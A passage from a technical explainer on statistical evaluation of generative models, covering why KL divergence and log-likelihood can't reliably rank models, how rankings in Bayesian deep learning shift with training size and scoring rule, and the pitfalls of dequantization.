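B's KL divergence grows without limit as B's probability for the event shrinks, and is infinite if that probability is zero, but the chance that the test set misses the event stays at 90%. If an event never occurs in N independent cases, its frequency could still plausibly be as high as about 3/N. A test set of 1,000 points therefore can't rule out an unseen event with a frequency of 0.3%, and it takes about 30,000 points to have a 95% chance of including the one-in-10,000 event.

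### Which measures samples can rank

Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, ask which measures of distance from the truth allow reliable rankings at all. An evaluation algorithm receives two models and a set of independent outcomes from the true distribution, and picks one model. Let f be a model's distance from the truth. The measure f is c-weakly evaluable if some algorithm and some sample size guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

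f(chosen model) ≤ c × f(other model) + ε

The sample size may depend on c, ε and δ, but the same size must work for every pair of models and every true distribution. If c is 1, the measure is strongly evaluable. A measure is estimable if samples can determine its value to any desired accuracy. Every estimable measure is strongly evaluable.

KL divergence isn't even weakly evaluable, however large c is. The proof uses two models that differ only on two rare outcomes:

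| Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 − η − ηe⁻ᴹ | 1 − η − ηe⁻ᴹ |
| First rare outcome | ηe⁻ᴹ | η |
| Second rare outcome | η | ηe⁻ᴹ |

Suppose a fair coin flip determines which model is the true distribution. The KL divergence from the true model to the other is ηM(1 − e⁻ᴹ), which is 2 nats if η is 1/10,000 and M is 20,000. But in about 90% of test sets of 1,000 outcomes, every outcome is the common one, which both models give the same probability. Any algorithm must then guess, so it picks the wrong model at least 45% of the time. A larger test set would solve this case, but the same problem would return with a smaller η and a larger M. A larger c doesn't help, because the true model's divergence is zero and so is any multiple of it.

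The proof doesn't depend on the unknown entropy, which cancels when two models are compared. The result is consistent with the convergence of held-out log-likelihood for any fixed pair of models with finite expected scores. A large enough test set exists for each such pair, but no single size is enough for all of them, and the data can't show which size a given pair needs. Aiyer and colleagues prove the same negative result for Rényi divergences of order above 1, which are related to KL divergence.

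The average of a bounded test is easier to estimate. A test assigns a number to each outcome, such as 1 if a program runs correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and a model is judged by the difference between the test's average under the model and its average under the true distribution. For a test with values between 0 and 1, about 4,600 outcomes are enough to estimate the true average to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution.

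Another measure is the largest difference over a class of tests. If the tests take only two values, this measure is strongly evaluable when the class has a finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit to how many points its tests can divide in every possible way. Otherwise it is evaluable only with c = 3 or more. This is the case for total variation, which allows every possible test, so an algorithm may choose a model almost three times as far from the truth as the other model.

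Held-out log-likelihood can't provide even this weaker guarantee for total variation. Suppose that the true probabilities of three outcomes are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. One model gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, so half of its samples are impossible. Another gives the second outcome a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and the first outcome nearly all the rest. The total variation from the true distribution is 0.5 for the first model and 0.1 for the second, but the first model ranks higher on expected log-likelihood, at −1.05 against −2.30. More test data only makes this ranking more certain.

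*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives a more extreme example with images. A model that produces white noise 99% of the time and otherwise samples from a good model scores at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, per image below the good model. Different models' scores on 32 by 32 pixel images can differ by thousands of nats, so this model could rank near the top.

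Log-likelihood ranks models reliably by total variation if at least one of them is very close to the truth. Aiyer and colleagues require that this model's probability for every outcome be within a factor of 1 ± Δ of the true probability, where Δ is of order ε². Nobody can check this condition on real data, because the true distribution is unknown.

They also examined two ways of limiting the influence of rare events. One counts how often a model gives an outcome less than a fixed fraction of its true probability. This measure isn't weakly evaluable, because a tiny change in the true distribution can push a common outcome across the threshold. The other leaves out a small share of the true distribution before averaging the log ratio. It isn't strongly evaluable, and log-likelihood can't evaluate it even weakly. It's an open question whether another algorithm can evaluate it weakly.

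### When the training set changes

A ranking of methods also depends on the data used to train them. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on one synthetic and four real regression datasets, using 30 to 500 training examples. For each training size, they drew 50 random training sets, trained every method on each, and scored the results on the same test set.

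Their main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the scoringrules software library's documentation, defines it as the Brier score for the forecast that the outcome exceeds a threshold, integrated over all thresholds. Unlike log-likelihood, it rewards probability placed near the outcome.

A statistical model of the 50 results gave the probability that dropout has a better average CRPS than a deep ensemble:

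| Training examples | Synthetic | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm (robot arm) | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

The order of the methods clearly reversed on two of the five datasets. Each average covers 50 training sets, so the reversals aren't noise from a single one. They suggest that the better method depends on the amount of training data. On Concrete, the order never became certain enough to pass the researchers' 0.95 threshold; the last value is below 0.95 before rounding.

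Even when one method is reliably better on average, a single experiment may not show it. With 50 examples from the synthetic dataset, the probability that dropout is better on average rounds to 1, but dropout would come out ahead in only 72% of new experiments.

The study varies the training data but not the test data, so all 50 results share the sampling error of one test set, which for Yacht has only 93 outcomes. The values near 0 and 1 therefore overstate how certain the ranking would be on new test data.

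The choice of score also changed the ranking. The table shows average results on the synthetic dataset with 50 training examples. Conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals from errors on examples kept out of training. To score this method, the researchers fitted a Gaussian to its intervals.

| Method | CRPS | Log-loss | Outcomes inside 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.192 | 0.96 | 69% |
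| Bayes by Backprop | 0.202 | 2.15 | 57% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.206 | 2.38 | 58% |
| Conformal prediction | 0.240 | 0.62 | 93% |
| Single network | 0.277 | 28.88 | 0% |
| SWAG, successful runs only | 1.287 | 1.84 | 89% |

The rank correlation between CRPS and log-loss is only 0.20. Log-loss heavily penalises intervals that are too narrow, so conformal prediction ranks first under log-loss and SWAG third. SWAG's intervals were about nine times as wide as dropout's, and CRPS penalises that width much more than log-loss does.

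### Remedies and their costs

The single network's log-loss was 28.88 with a minimum of 0.05 on its predicted standard deviations, and more than a million without one, because the standard deviations had shrunk almost to zero. The choice of minimum largely determines such a score. For a prediction that misses by 0.4, raising the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers the log-loss from 29.9 to 6.6.

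For classifiers, researchers can mix every prediction with a small share of a uniform distribution, as Chlon and colleagues did with a weight of 1%. With that weight and ten classes, no loss can exceed log(10/0.01) = 6.9 nats, and mixing raises a model's loss by at most 0.01 nats per outcome. That is as large as the gap in the first example, but most of it cancels in the comparison if every model's loss rises by about the same amount. The mixture is still a probability distribution, so the KL identity applies to it. Raising small probabilities to a minimum without reducing the others would make the probabilities sum to more than 100%.

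A bounded loss permits a guarantee for any true distribution, but for these ten classes, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 3.5 million test points to estimate a difference to within 0.01 nats with 95% confidence. The floor also limits the penalty for neglecting rare events. An event with a frequency of one in 10,000 can add at most 0.0007 nats to the average loss, which is sensible only if neglecting it would do little harm in use.

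Other scoring rules have the same drawback. The Brier score is bounded, but giving that event a probability of zero raises the expected score by only 0.00000001. CRPS is unbounded for continuous outcomes, but for a very narrow forecast it grows only in proportion to the error.

Zhan and colleagues prefer CRPS because it varies less than log-loss between training sets. Lower variation makes a ranking more reliable only if the gaps between methods don't shrink by as large a factor. In their synthetic results with 50 training examples, log-loss separates dropout from the deep ensemble better than CRPS does. The gap between the two methods is about 1.9 times the combined standard deviation under log-loss and 0.6 times under CRPS.

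Repeating the train/test split shows how much a ranking depends on one split, but it requires retraining every method for each split. The splits also overlap, so 50 splits provide much less information than 50 new datasets. On Energy, two random training sets of 200 from the pool of 538 share about 74 examples on average. Repeating the split also can't add events that are missing from the whole dataset.

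Researchers can report ties without extra data by calling two models tied unless their paired difference exceeds a chosen number of standard errors. The result may not be a simple ranking, because A can tie with B and B with C while A clearly beats C. A leaderboard with one error bar per model can't show this, so researchers have to publish the paired comparisons as well.

### Continuous densities on discrete data

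Log-likelihood can also rise without limit when a model gives a continuous density to data that take only certain values, such as whole-number wine ratings. The model can place a narrow spike of density at each whole number, and making the spikes ten times narrower raises every score by log 10, or 2.30 nats. Since test ratings are whole numbers too, the gain is the same on held-out data. Deshpande and colleagues trace this problem to work published in 2005.

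Suppose tasters use six ratings. One model assigns each rating its true probability for every wine and uses spikes with a standard deviation of 0.01. Another gives all six ratings equal probability for every wine and uses spikes with a standard deviation of 0.001. Compared with the first model, the second loses at most log 6 = 1.79 nats per test point from its equal probabilities but gains log 10 = 2.30 from its narrower spikes, so it scores at least 0.51 nats higher.

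The usual remedy is to add random noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1, to each whole number. Theis and colleagues show that the expected score on the noisy data is then at most

average of log Q(x)

where Q(x) is the probability that the model's density gives to the interval from x to x + 1. Because Q(x) can't exceed 1, the expected score can't exceed zero. *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization* (2020) points out that this bound makes it possible to compare continuous models with discrete ones.

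The bound is tighter for some models than for others, so it can change their order. Suppose every wine is rated 6, and three models each predict a Gaussian centred on 6.5, the midpoint of the interval from 6 to 7.

| Standard deviation | Expected score with noise | log Q(6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.39 | −0.38 |
| 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | −2.78 | 0.00 |

The third model is almost certain of the right rating but ranks last when noise is added, because much of the noise falls where the model's density is very low. For a single Gaussian outcome, researchers can avoid this by scoring Q directly. For images, Q is an integral over thousands of pixel values and is usually too hard to compute, so researchers rely on the noise. This can cause another problem for diffusion models, according to *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025). These models learn from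 images with Gaussian noise, and testing them on images with uniform noise lowers the likelihood they assign.
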